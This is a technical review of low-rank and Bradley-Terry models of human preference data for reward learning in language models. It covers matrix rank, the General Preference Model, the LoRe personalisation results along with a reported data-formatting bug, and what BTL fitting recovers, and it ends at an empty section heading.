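For $n$ responses to one prompt, let $m_{ij}$ be the log-odds that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$. Since $m_{ji} = -m_{ij}$, the matrix $M$ of these log-odds is skew-symmetric. Its rank is the number of linearly independent rows. This rank describes how responses compare with each other, which is a separate question from whether people differ from one another in only a few ways.

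Here are two such matrices for responses A, B and C, in units of $\log 2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the left matrix, A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and A beats C by 4 to 1, as BTL requires. In the right matrix, each response beats the next by 2 to 1 in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Both matrices have rank 2, so low rank doesn't imply transitivity. On the left, the third row is twice the second row minus the first, and on the right, the three rows add up to zero.

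Every BTL matrix has rank 2, unless all the scores are equal. Its entries are $s_i - s_j$, so each row is a linear combination of a row of ones and the row of scores. No preference matrix can have rank 1 or 3, because the non-zero eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs, $i\tau$ and $-i\tau$. BTL therefore has the lowest rank possible for preferences that aren't all even, and the next possible rank is 4.

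Any matrix of rank 2 has the form

$$m_{ij} = x_i y_j - y_i x_j,$$

with two numbers per response. We can picture response $i$ as an arrow from the origin to the point $(x_i, y_i)$. It beats response $j$ if the shorter turn from its arrow to $j$'s is anticlockwise, and the log-odds are the product of the two lengths and the sine of the angle between them. BTL is the case $x_i = s_i$ and $y_i = 1$, which puts all the arrows in the upper half of the plane. For rock-paper-scissors, the three arrows have equal lengths and are 120 degrees apart.

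### A test with four responses

Three responses can never refute rank 2, because every skew-symmetric matrix with three rows has rank 0 or 2. A cycle among three responses is evidence against BTL but not against a rank-2 model. With four responses, the rank is at most 2 exactly when

$$m_{12}m_{34} - m_{13}m_{24} + m_{14}m_{23} = 0.$$

The determinant of the matrix is the square of the left-hand side, so the rank is 4 whenever the left-hand side isn't zero. With more than four responses, every set of four must satisfy the condition.

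BTL scores always satisfy this equation, but the annotator who picks the better response 75% of the time, however large the difference, violates it. All six log-odds are $\log 3$, so the left-hand side is $(\log 3)^2$, about 1.21, and the matrix has rank 4. These choices are still strongly transitive. A population in which half the annotators follow the same ranking without error and the other half guess would produce the same win rates. Neither case involves a cycle, so a high rank doesn't imply that preferences are cyclic.

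A rank-2 model can also fit better than the exact rank suggests. For this annotator, the best rank-2 approximation by least squares captures 97% of the total squared log-odds, and the best BTL approximation captures 83%. The rank-2 approximation predicts win rates of 72% for neighbours in the ranking, 79% for responses two places apart and 72% for the best against the worst. BTL predicts 63%, 75% and 84% for the same pairs. A rank-2 model can therefore fit considerably better than BTL even when the choices contain no cycle.

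BTL has $n-1$ free parameters, a rank-2 model has $2n-3$, and an unrestricted table has $n(n-1)/2$. The rank-2 model has $2n$ coordinates, but three kinds of change leave every log-odds the same: rotating all the arrows together, shearing the plane, and stretching one axis while shrinking the other by the same factor. The difference between the number of pairs and the number of parameters is the number of independent checks when people compare every pair:

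| Responses | Pairs | BTL parameters | Rank-2 parameters | Checks on BTL | Checks on rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 15 | 28 | 21 |

The check on four responses needs many votes. If the better response wins 75% of the time in every pair, an analyst needs about 210 votes on each of the six pairs, or about 1,250 in total, to have an 80% chance of rejecting rank 2 at the 5% level. Rejecting BTL with three of the same responses takes about 310 votes in total. If the better response wins only 60% of the time, rejecting rank 2 takes about 1,200 votes per pair, because the condition multiplies log-odds together and the products are tiny when win rates are near 50%.

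Spreading the votes thinly over many prompts doesn't solve this problem. An analyst can test BTL by comparing how often single votes form cycles in each direction, but there is no similar test for rank 2. The expected value of any statistic based on a fixed number of votes per pair is a polynomial in the win rates, while the four-response condition involves products of log-odds. No polynomial in the win rates is zero for every rank-2 matrix unless it is zero for all matrices.

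### Which majorities a rank-2 model allows

The majorities alone can sometimes rule out rank 2. Suppose response 1 beats the other three, which form a cycle: 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 2. Then $m_{24}$ is negative and the other five log-odds in the condition are positive, so all three terms add to the total and it can't be zero. Geometrically, the arrows of three responses in a cycle must surround the origin, but a response can only beat those whose arrows lie within half a turn of its own in one direction, so it can't beat all three.

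Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021), in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, prove that some rank-2 matrix has the same majorities if and only if no four responses form this pattern or its mirror image, in which one response loses to all three responses in a cycle. Of the 64 possible patterns of winners among four responses, 24 are rankings, 24 contain cycles but are possible under rank 2, and 16 are impossible under rank 2.

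They also show how to build every pattern that rank 2 allows, by starting with a ranking, choosing any group of responses, and reversing every result between that group and the rest. For example, reversing B's results in the ranking A, B, C gives a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. In the picture with arrows, this turns B's arrow by 180 degrees.

This limitation could matter for language model responses. One response to a factual question might be correct while three others are wrong in different ways, and people's preferences among the wrong ones might form a cycle, depending on which flaw stands out in each comparison. A rank-2 model cannot represent both this cycle and a preference for the correct response over all three.

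Pooled votes can form a rank-2 cycle even if no individual chooses in a cycle. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) proves that three voters, each with a fixed ranking, can produce every pattern of majorities that rank 2 allows, with each majority 2 to 1. So a low-rank model may fit pooled votes better than BTL only because annotators disagree with each other.

### The General Preference Model

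The best-known low-rank model for language model responses is the General Preference Model (GPM), from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Instead of a reward, a language model with an extra output layer produces an embedding for each response, a vector $v_i$ with $2k$ numbers. The log-odds of response $i$ over response $j$ are

$$m_{ij} = \langle R v_i, v_j \rangle, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & & \\ 1 & 0 & & \\ & & \ddots & \\ & & & \end{pmatrix},$$

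where $R$ repeats the two-by-two block $k$ times along its diagonal. The operator $R$ rotates each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. With $k = 1$, the formula is $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$ again, and each further pair of coordinates adds another term of the same form. The matrix for one prompt therefore has rank at most $2k$.

To compare 64 responses with each other, GPM processes each one once and then does a little arithmetic for each pair, while a network that reads both responses together has to process all 2,016 pairs. GPM's prediction also doesn't depend on which response comes first, because swapping $i$ and $j$ only changes the sign of the log-odds.

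By the paper's expressiveness theorem, embeddings of this kind can reproduce any skew-symmetric matrix. The construction gives each of $n$ responses $2n$ numbers: $n$ that are all zero except for a one in the response's own position, and $n$ that are half of its row of the log-odds matrix. These embeddings store the whole matrix, so the theorem doesn't imply that a few dimensions are enough. The experiments use between two and eight dimensions, and a two-dimensional embedding cannot represent one response being preferred to every response in a cycle.

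The trained model differs from the formula in two ways. It scales every embedding to length 1, and it multiplies each two-dimensional term by a weight computed from the prompt. In two dimensions, the log-odds are then

$$m_{ij} = \lambda \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle of response $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight for the prompt. This version has only $n$ free parameters per prompt instead of $2n-3$, and BTL is no longer an exact special case. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the log-odds of A over C are always less than the sum of the other two, because the sine of a sum of two such angles is less than the sum of their sines. The model can approach BTL with small angles and a large weight, but it can't make A's lead over C larger than BTL predicts. It therefore couldn't fit the earlier population in which annotators disagreed only about B, where A beat C by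 20 to 1 and BTL predicted 7 to 1.

### What the GPM experiments test

The team built cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, on which GPM predicted 100% of preferences correctly and a BTL reward model predicted between 50% and 62.9%. A model that gives each response a single score can predict at most 66.7% of preferences correctly on cycles of three. The result confirms that GPM can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that human preferences contain them, because the researchers constructed these cycles.

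The second experiment used RewardBench, which tests whether a model identifies the better of two responses. The team trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the base, BTL scored 74.85% and the best GPM, with six dimensions, scored 82.29%. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, BTL scored 90.56% and GPM with eight dimensions scored 91.90%.

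RewardBench doesn't test rank, because one number per response is enough to fit any set of separate pairs. GPM's advantage on it must therefore come from how the network learns and generalises, not from representing cycles that BTL can't. Small design choices had a similar effect. For Llama with two dimensions, removing the fixed length, the prompt weights or both moved the score between 90.74% and 91.50%. Going from two dimensions to eight raised it by 0.53 points.

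Most of the large gain for Gemma also disappeared when another team retrained the models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports 79.76% for BTL and 80.99% for a two-dimensional GPM on the same benchmark, a gap of 1.2 points compared with the original two-dimensional gap of 5.5. GPM's score hardly changed, while BTL's rose by almost 5 points, so the original BTL model was probably a weak baseline.

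On RewardBench 2, a harder successor that mostly asks for the best of four responses, the retrained models nearly tied:

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BTL | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, two dimensions | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, four dimensions | 56.40% | 69.69% |

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes a hybrid that gives each response a score as well as an embedding. It builds on a result from game theory that any log-odds matrix splits in exactly one way into a difference of scores and a remainder whose rows add up to zero:

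$$m_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} m_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j c_{ij} = 0.$$

Each score $r_i$ is the response's average log-odds against the whole set, counting zero for the comparison with itself. The paper calls the first part transitive and the second part cyclic, but the second part can be large even when no cycle exists. Suppose people prefer A to B by 2 to 1, B to C by 2 to 1, and A to C 70% of the time. The scores are then 0.51, 0 and −0.51, which imply log-odds of 1.03 for A over C, but the actual log-odds are 0.85. In the remainder, A leads B, B leads C, and C leads A, each by 0.18. The majorities still give the order A, B, C, so a non-zero "cyclic" part only means that BTL fails.

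The hybrid model adds a GPM term to a BTL reward:

$$m_{ij} = r_i - r_j + \langle R v_i, v_j \rangle.$$

A response with a high enough reward can now beat every response in a cycle, which a two-dimensional GPM cannot represent. The rewards and a two-dimensional embedding together allow a matrix of rank 4, so the fairest comparison is with a four-dimensional GPM. That model can also represent a response that beats every response in a cycle, using two coordinates for the cycle and two for that response's advantage over it.

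Four dimensions are enough for GPM to put a response above a cycle of any length, using a construction in the paper's own proof. The paper also argues that no fixed dimension is enough for every possible cycle, but its proof applies only when the embeddings of the responses in the cycle are fixed before choosing one that beats them all. More complicated patterns need more dimensions. Rajkumar and colleagues show that with $n$ items, some patterns of majorities require a rank that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

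The team tested the hybrid on its constructed cycles of three responses, plus a fourth response that beats the other three. Three of the six pairs include the best response, and the other three form the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned which response was best, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid reached 75% sooner than a four-dimensional GPM and had a higher final accuracy, while a two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle.

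On RewardBench 2, the hybrid with a two-dimensional embedding scored 57.63% with Gemma and 70.95% with Llama, about one point above the best of the other models in each case. The paper points to the part of the benchmark where several answers are equally correct. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% on that part and BTL scored 73.53%. Scores there move in steps of 0.98 points, so the hybrid led by one step, apparently a single prompt. The overall gain is also no larger than the effect of details unrelated to cycles. With Llama and a four-dimensional embedding, letting the embeddings vary in length raised the hybrid's score from 70.67% to 71.25%.

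The size of the hybrid's second term can measure how cyclic human preferences are only if the embeddings average to zero, since otherwise the term also contains part of the ranking. In a trained Gemma model, the average embedding was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The team acknowledges that the term may be capturing some of the ranking. Training on one pair per prompt makes the problem worse, because such data cannot reveal cycles.

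### Approximately low rank

GPM's formula has a precursor in models of competitive games. In 2016, Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims gave each player a "blade" vector $a_i$ for attack and a "chest" vector $b_i$ for defence. In the version of their blade-chest model that uses inner products, the log-odds that player $i$ beats player $j$ are

$$m_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j - b_i \cdot a_j.$$

With $K$ numbers in each vector, the matrix has rank at most $2K$. With $K = 1$, this is the general rank-2 model.

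An exact limit on rank may be too strict if a few strong influences and many weak ones affect people's choices. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) instead limits the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures the size of one component of the matrix, so the matrix can have many small components as long as their total size is within the limit. The method finds the skew-symmetric matrix within this limit that makes the observed results most probable. It repeatedly adjusts the matrix to fit the results better. If an adjustment takes the matrix over the limit, the method subtracts the same amount from every singular value, setting any that would become negative to zero, to bring the matrix back within the limit. Unlike fitting the blade-chest model, this search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only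 locally best.

Lee and Chen prove that the average squared error in the win rates shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the typical number of opponents per item. In general, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Halving this error therefore takes four times as many opponents per item. The guarantee applies to large numbers of items, so it is of little use for the handful of responses that developers usually collect for a prompt.

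They tested the method on two sets of match results, holding out 30% of the matches for testing. For StarCraft II, a strategy video game, the data covered 1,958 professional players, and only 1.9% of the possible pairs had met in the training data. The model predicted 76.6% of the test matches correctly, compared with 71.3% for BTL. For men's professional tennis, with 723 players, BTL was slightly better, at 65.8% compared with 65.2%. Neither dataset involves people judging text.

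The StarCraft result shows that a flexible model can do much better than BTL even when few pairs of players have met. Cycles are a plausible reason, since players can choose army units that counter each other. But neither model accounts for changes in players' skill over time, and a more flexible model may fit some of those changes.

Lee and Chen report that 70% of triples in the fitted StarCraft table violate transitivity. Their definition is close to strong stochastic transitivity, so most of these triples need not be cycles. If every log-odds in the table were an independent random number, 75% of triples would violate the condition. The model inferred the win rates for most pairs, so estimation error could account for many of the violations.

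### Ranking responses when preferences form cycles

Even when preferences form cycles, a developer may need a single ranking, for instance to keep the best few responses. One approach is to choose the order that would be most probable if people voted once on each pair. Ranking a response below one it usually beats reduces the order's log-probability by the log-odds of that response winning, so the best order has the smallest total of these reductions. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast for every large problem.

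*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a fast, exact method for finding the most probable ranking when the log-odds have rank 2. The method lays the responses' arrows end to end and adds one more arrow from the end of the chain back to its start. It then sorts all the arrows anticlockwise by angle and reads off the ranking, starting just after the added arrow. This works because the arrows, laid end to end, form a closed polygon. The log-probability of an order rises with the polygon's signed area, which is largest when the arrows are in order of angle. If the log-odds fit BTL, the method sorts the responses by score.

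An example from the paper, with the log-odds divided by 10 to make them realistic, shows that the sizes of the majorities matter:

| Pair | Win rate of the first response |
|---|---|
| C against A | 92% |
| A against B | 82% |
| A against D | 69% |
| D against C | 65% |
| B against C | 62% |
| B against D | 55% |

These log-odds satisfy the four-response condition. The order A, B, D, C agrees with five of the six majorities, but it contradicts the largest one, C's win over A. The order C, A, B, D contradicts two small majorities instead and is about four times as probable. In random rank-2 examples, the order that agreed with the most majorities was not the most probable one 14.7% of the time with four items and 63.6% of the time with 32.

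Fitting a rank-2 matrix before ranking items can also reduce noise. Liu and colleagues simulated 14 items whose true log-odds had rank 2. They ranked the items by applying their method to the best rank-2 approximation of the observed log-odds, then compared the result with the exact best order for the observed log-odds. The rank-2 method gave the better order in 68.6% of simulations with four votes per pair and in 85.7% with 64 votes per pair. This advantage depends on the true matrix having rank 2, which is uncertain for human preferences.

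### Estimates of rank from real choices

No one seems to have published an estimate of the rank of the log-odds matrix from repeated human judgments of responses to one prompt. The closest result uses language models as judges and compares whole systems. Liu and colleagues used ten such judges' comparisons of 63 systems on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. They built 3,600 small tables, each covering one judge, seven systems of similar strength and five questions. The best rank-2 approximation captured 89.2% of the squared log-odds on average.

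That figure is hard to interpret. A table of seven systems has rank at most 6, so the best rank-2 approximation captures at least a third of the total, even if the results are random. Sampling noise, however, lowers the share it captures. In the simulations where the true rank was 2, the approximation captured 47.6% with four votes per pair and 87.7% with 64. BTL also has rank 2, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much it would capture alone.

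The tables give little support for strong cycles. About 35% of them contained a cycle among the majorities, but the rank-2 approximation also contained one in only 103 of those 1,249 tables. The judges had also scored each answer separately, so the comparisons on any one question had to be transitive, and every cycle came from adding up the results of five questions.

Chawla and colleagues did collect repeated choices on every pair for language models' own preferences. These data could be used to estimate rank directly, but they used them to fit mixtures of rankings. A good fit for a mixture doesn't imply that the pooled log-odds have low rank, because mixing BTL rankings can raise the rank, as it does in the population of perfect rankers and guessers.

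Rank-2 models show almost no gain on held-out Arena votes, but that result is about whole language models and may not hold for responses to a single prompt. Datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference have too few judgments per pair to settle this. If the departures were as large as those of the annotator who is right 75% of the time, a test of rank 2 would need about 1,250 votes for each set of four responses. The roughly 120,000 judgments in HelpSteer3-Preference, spread over fewer prompts, would then have been enough to test nearly 100 prompts.

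## Low-rank models of differences between annotators and tasks

Low rank can also describe how people differ from one another. Imagine a table with annotators as rows, responses as columns, and each annotator's score for each response in the cells. Each row is an ordinary set of BTL scores, so each annotator's choices fit BTL. The low-rank assumption is that a few shared reward functions, or factors, generate all the rows. Annotators then differ only in the weight they give each factor:

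$$s_{ui} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, f_k(i),$$

where $f_k(i)$ is the score of response $i$ on factor $k$ and $w_{uk}$ is annotator $u$'s weight for that factor. With $K$ factors, the table has rank at most $K$. However many factors there are, each annotator's own log-odds matrix has rank at most 2. The same model can describe kinds of task instead of annotators, with language models as the columns.

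### Two factors and three annotators

Suppose the two factors are detail and clarity. Response A scores 4 on detail and 0 on clarity, B scores 2 and 4, and C scores 0 and 2.

| Annotator | Weight on detail | Weight on clarity | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The table of scores has rank 2, because the second row is the average of the other two. The annotators' pooled choices don't fit BTL, even though each annotator's own choices do. If the three annotators vote equally often, B beats A 61% of the time and A beats C 61% of the time. From those two rates, BTL predicts that B beats C 71% of the time, but the actual rate is 88%, because all three annotators score B two points higher than C.

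They don't form a cycle, and two factors with weights like these could never produce one if annotators made no errors. As weight moves from clarity to detail, the gap between two responses changes linearly, so it changes sign at most once. With an odd number of annotators, the majority therefore always agrees with the annotator whose weights are in the middle, and that annotator's ranking has no cycles. Negative weights make cycles possible. An annotator with a weight of −1 on both factors ranks the responses C, A, B. Together with the first and third annotators, this gives the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which form the earlier Condorcet cycle.

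In a one-factor model, all annotators with positive weights have the same ranking, and a larger weight only makes an annotator's choices more consistent. One factor can therefore represent differences in care or attention, but the only difference in taste it can represent is between annotators with exactly opposite preferences.

### LoRe

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this factorisation to reward models. It can't store a column for every possible response, so it computes the factors from the text. A fixed, pretrained reward model turns a prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a learned matrix turns those into $K$ factor scores $f(x,y)$. Training fits this matrix and every training user's weights together, using the BTL likelihood. Each user's weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

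For a new user, LoRe keeps the factors fixed and fits only the weights to that user's comparisons:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} -\log \sigma\big(w \cdot [f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)]\big).$$

With five factors, this requires estimating four free parameters instead of the 4,096 in a separate linear reward model, so a few comparisons might be enough.

The table compares LoRe with a single BTL reward model on new users' choices:

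| Data | New users | Comparisons to fit each new user | Single model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 20 real | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
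| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

In PersonalLLM, each simulated user's score for a response is a weighted average of the scores from ten reward models, so the table of users' scores has rank at most ten by construction. The results are therefore not evidence about human preferences.

The Reddit data are human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. LoRe's lead over the single model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training user supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, mostly because the single model improved. Some of the original lead may therefore reflect how well each model learns from little data rather than differences between workers.

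The PRISM result, which looks the most impressive, is unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in LoRe's released code. It formatted the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the winner from the punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. The published accuracy was 71%, not 98%, but the LoRe team indicated in correspondence that the bug had affected their published numbers.

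Bose and colleagues chose the number of factors by cross-validation from a range of 2 to 50, but don't report the values they chose. Their results therefore can't show how many factors it takes to model people's preferences, or whether one would have been enough.

### Weights from annotators' characteristics

LoRe needs some choices from each new user. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead predict a person's preferences from characteristics such as age and education. If $z$ is a list of $d_z$ such characteristics and $\phi(x,y)$ a list of $d_\phi$ features of the prompt and response, the reward is

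$$r(z, x, y) = z^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y).$$

Each entry of the matrix $\Theta$ describes how one characteristic changes the value of one feature. Limiting $\Theta$ to rank $K$ means that characteristics affect preferences through only $K$ factors. In one of the paper's simulations, $\Theta$ is 20 by 29, so it has 580 free parameters, or 138 if the rank is 3.

The method first estimates the factors, then uses the remaining data to find which reward functions are still plausible. It chooses responses that do well under the least favourable of these, to avoid relying on rewards that the data barely constrain. Lee and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible choices has a bound that shrinks like $\sqrt{(d_z + d_\phi)K/N}$ for $N$ comparisons. Without the low-rank assumption, the corresponding bound is $\sqrt{d_z d_\phi/N}$. Ignoring constants, the first bound is about half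 the second for the simulated sizes above.

The model could also help when annotators differ from users. If most annotators are students and most users are young children, a developer could reweight the predicted preferences towards children. This works only if the recorded characteristics explain the difference in preferences.

In simulations with true ranks of 1, 3 and 5, the method beat two others that ignored the low-rank structure, though its advantage shrank as the rank rose. It also did better on PersonalLLM, but there Lee and colleagues generated the user characteristics at random, built a low-rank $\Theta$ themselves and drew the choices from a BTL model. The experiments show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but they don't test whether real people satisfy those assumptions.

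### Ranking language models by task

*Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses 81,150 human votes from Arena on 30 language models, sorted into ten task categories such as mathematics. Within each category, the votes follow BTL. The scores form a matrix with a row for each category and a column for each language model, and a few factors shared by all the categories generate them. Votes on one kind of task can therefore improve the ranking for another.

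To choose the number of factors, they fitted BTL separately to each category and split the resulting table of scores into components. They used rank 3 because the three largest components captured over 94% of the table's total squared size. This high percentage is weak evidence for three real factors, because a model that is good at one task tends to be good at others. If a single overall ranking accounted for 90% of the total and the rest were independent noise in every cell, the three largest components would still capture about 95%, by a rough calculation.

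Li and colleagues then hid some of the votes and tried to recover each category's top five models, as ranked by separate BTL fits to all the votes. The errors below are on a scale where 0 is perfect:

| Share of votes used | Error with rank 3 | Error with separate BTL fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.577 | 0.654 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.427 |
| 20% | 0.294 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.221 | 0.198 |

Sharing information between categories helps when votes are scarce. The reversal at 50% doesn't refute the rank-3 model, because the rankings treated as correct also came from separate BTL fits, and at 50% the two sets of fits had half the votes in common. But Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with a single ranking for all categories, which also shares information and might have done as well with few votes.

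They also calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model. With 20% of the votes, the low-rank method confirmed in 22% of trials that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the top ten in mathematics, while separate fits never did. With all the votes, both methods always confirmed it, and the separate fits gave a slightly narrower range of ranks (6.1 places, compared with 7.4 for the low-rank method).

Even if the table had rank 3, its factors could reflect the models' abilities as well as voters' tastes, as with the Arena votes split by language.

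### How many factors human choices support

Testing the number of factors directly requires several people to judge the same pairs. Suppose $N$ annotators all judge the same $M$ pairs, with no response in more than one pair. If we knew every annotator's log-odds for every pair, the number of independent checks on a model with $K$ factors would be

$$(N-K)(M-K).$$

If ten annotators all judged the same ten pairs, there would be 64 checks on a two-factor model. If each pair has only one annotator, there are none, because one factor can match every log-odds. We can give every annotator a weight of 1 and set the gap for each pair to its only annotator's log-odds. Any evidence for more factors then depends on assumptions about how reward relates to the text.

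PRISM has this problem, because its participants didn't share prompts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) therefore used language models to simulate users and supply 50 judgments per prompt. It used the same kind of factorisation as LoRe and varied the number of factors. Adding factors beyond six hardly improved predictions, and the components of the table of judgments also became much smaller at about that point. Six factors may be enough to describe the simulated users, but real PRISM participants didn't make these judgments.

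The best number of factors for prediction can also differ from the number that generated the data. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) simulates raters whose ratings depend only on 13 known features of the text, such as length and the number of adverbs. Models with 32 or 128 learned features adapted well to a new rater from 30 examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a test with 28 real volunteers. They fitted each person's weights to 15 choices, then asked for 15 more choices between GPT-4o's normal response and a personalised version. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). This shows that the changes were popular, but not that they had to differ from person to person. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, for example, the same adjustment for everybody would have worked too. Giving some volunteers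 responses tailored to somebody else would have tested whether the individual tailoring mattered.

Later papers nevertheless treat it as established that people's preferences are low-dimensional. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites LoRe and Shenfeld et al. for the observation that a low-dimensional space can capture the diversity of annotators' preferences, and reuses LoRe's factors to add new annotators efficiently.

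### A test that found no gain from personal weights

Eldagla and colleagues ran the missing comparison on real choices. They split each person's weights into a shared average and a personal deviation, and allowed negative weights. After fitting, they set all the deviations to zero to measure how much they contribute.

Their main data were choices by 200 English-speaking participants in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The dataset's responses were deliberately varied, which should favour personalisation. The pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Their model was about 3 percentage points more accurate, whether it used 1, 5, 8, 10 or 20 factors, and removing the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Personal deviations also gave no benefit for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, or when the team removed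 the penalty that keeps the deviations small.

The corrected version of LoRe did worse. With five or more factors, it scored about 3 points below the pretrained reward model. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. With one factor, it nearly matched the pretrained model.

Fitting weights to new people didn't help either. For 60 participants left out of training, the shared average weights correctly predicted 66.6% of choices. Adding personal deviations lowered this to 65.4% when they were fitted to five comparisons, and to 66.1% when they were fitted to 50. On PRISM, too, a person's own fitted weights predicted their choices no better than another participant's weights did.

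The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. In an artificial population of 60 users, each user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. The team also added artificial preferences to PRISM's real response data, making two groups of users want exactly opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 comparisons per user. But real preferences are unlikely to be so opposed, and the method could have missed weaker ones.

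The number of labels per person limits what any such study can find. If two responses typically differ by one unit on a factor, $n$ choices can estimate a person's weight on that factor with a standard error no smaller than about $2/\sqrt{n}$, even when everything else is known. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reports medians of 7 comparisons per user for Chatbot Arena and 22 for PRISM, after keeping only data suitable for personalisation. The smallest possible standard errors are then about 0.76 and 0.43. A weight of 0.43 turns an even choice into a 61% preference, so even fairly large differences between people would be hard to detect. Researchers who choose the rank by how well the model predicts will tend to drop real factors that they can't estimate precisely, so a small rank may mean only that each person supplied few labels.

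Scarce labels are a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment, where 225 comparisons would give a standard error of about 0.13 for a single factor. But all the rewards in this test were linear functions of the numbers from one pretrained reward model. That model was trained to give each response the same score for everyone, so its numbers may omit features on which people's tastes differ.

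Accuracy also doesn't capture every difference between annotators. If one person has a weight of 2 on a single factor and another has 0.5, a model predicts the same favourite for both in every pair, even though the first chooses much more consistently. Giving each person their own weight would therefore not change the accuracy. The log loss of the predicted probabilities could reveal such differences. Community Alignment's prompts with ten or more annotators could also help test the number of factors without relying on a pretrained reward model, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

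## What reward learning recovers when the model is false

Fitting BTL produces scores even when people's choices violate the product rule, and developers train language models on those scores. When choices violate the rule, what the scores measure depends on which pairs people compared and which other responses the dataset contains.

### The closest BTL model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the choice probabilities without assuming that any scores produced them. For one prompt, let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that people prefer response $i$ to $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. With unlimited data, the BTL loss is

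$$\mathcal{L}(s) = C + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right], \qquad q_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - s_j),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the scores. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero only when they are equal. Training therefore finds the BTL model closest to people's choices, giving each pair a weight equal to its share of the comparisons. If BTL is true, the fit recovers the win rate of every compared pair.

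This measure of distance penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time, the penalty for predicting 99% is nearly five times the penalty for predicting 81%, although both predictions are off by nine percentage points.

BTL is exact when the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of the two responses' strengths, as in the original formula. Pukdee and colleagues also give a sufficient condition on how the records arise. BTL is exact if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser are independent draws from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score is then

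$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

A developer can satisfy this condition without asking anyone for a preference. Suppose a strong model writes every "winner" and a weak model writes every "loser". The strong model produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and the weak one with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%. In the data, A beats B by 3 to 1, B beats C by 5 to 1 and A beats C by 15 to 1, which fits BTL exactly because 3 × 5 = 15. But the scores measure how likely the strong model is to write a response relative to the weak one, which may differ from how much people like it.

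### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

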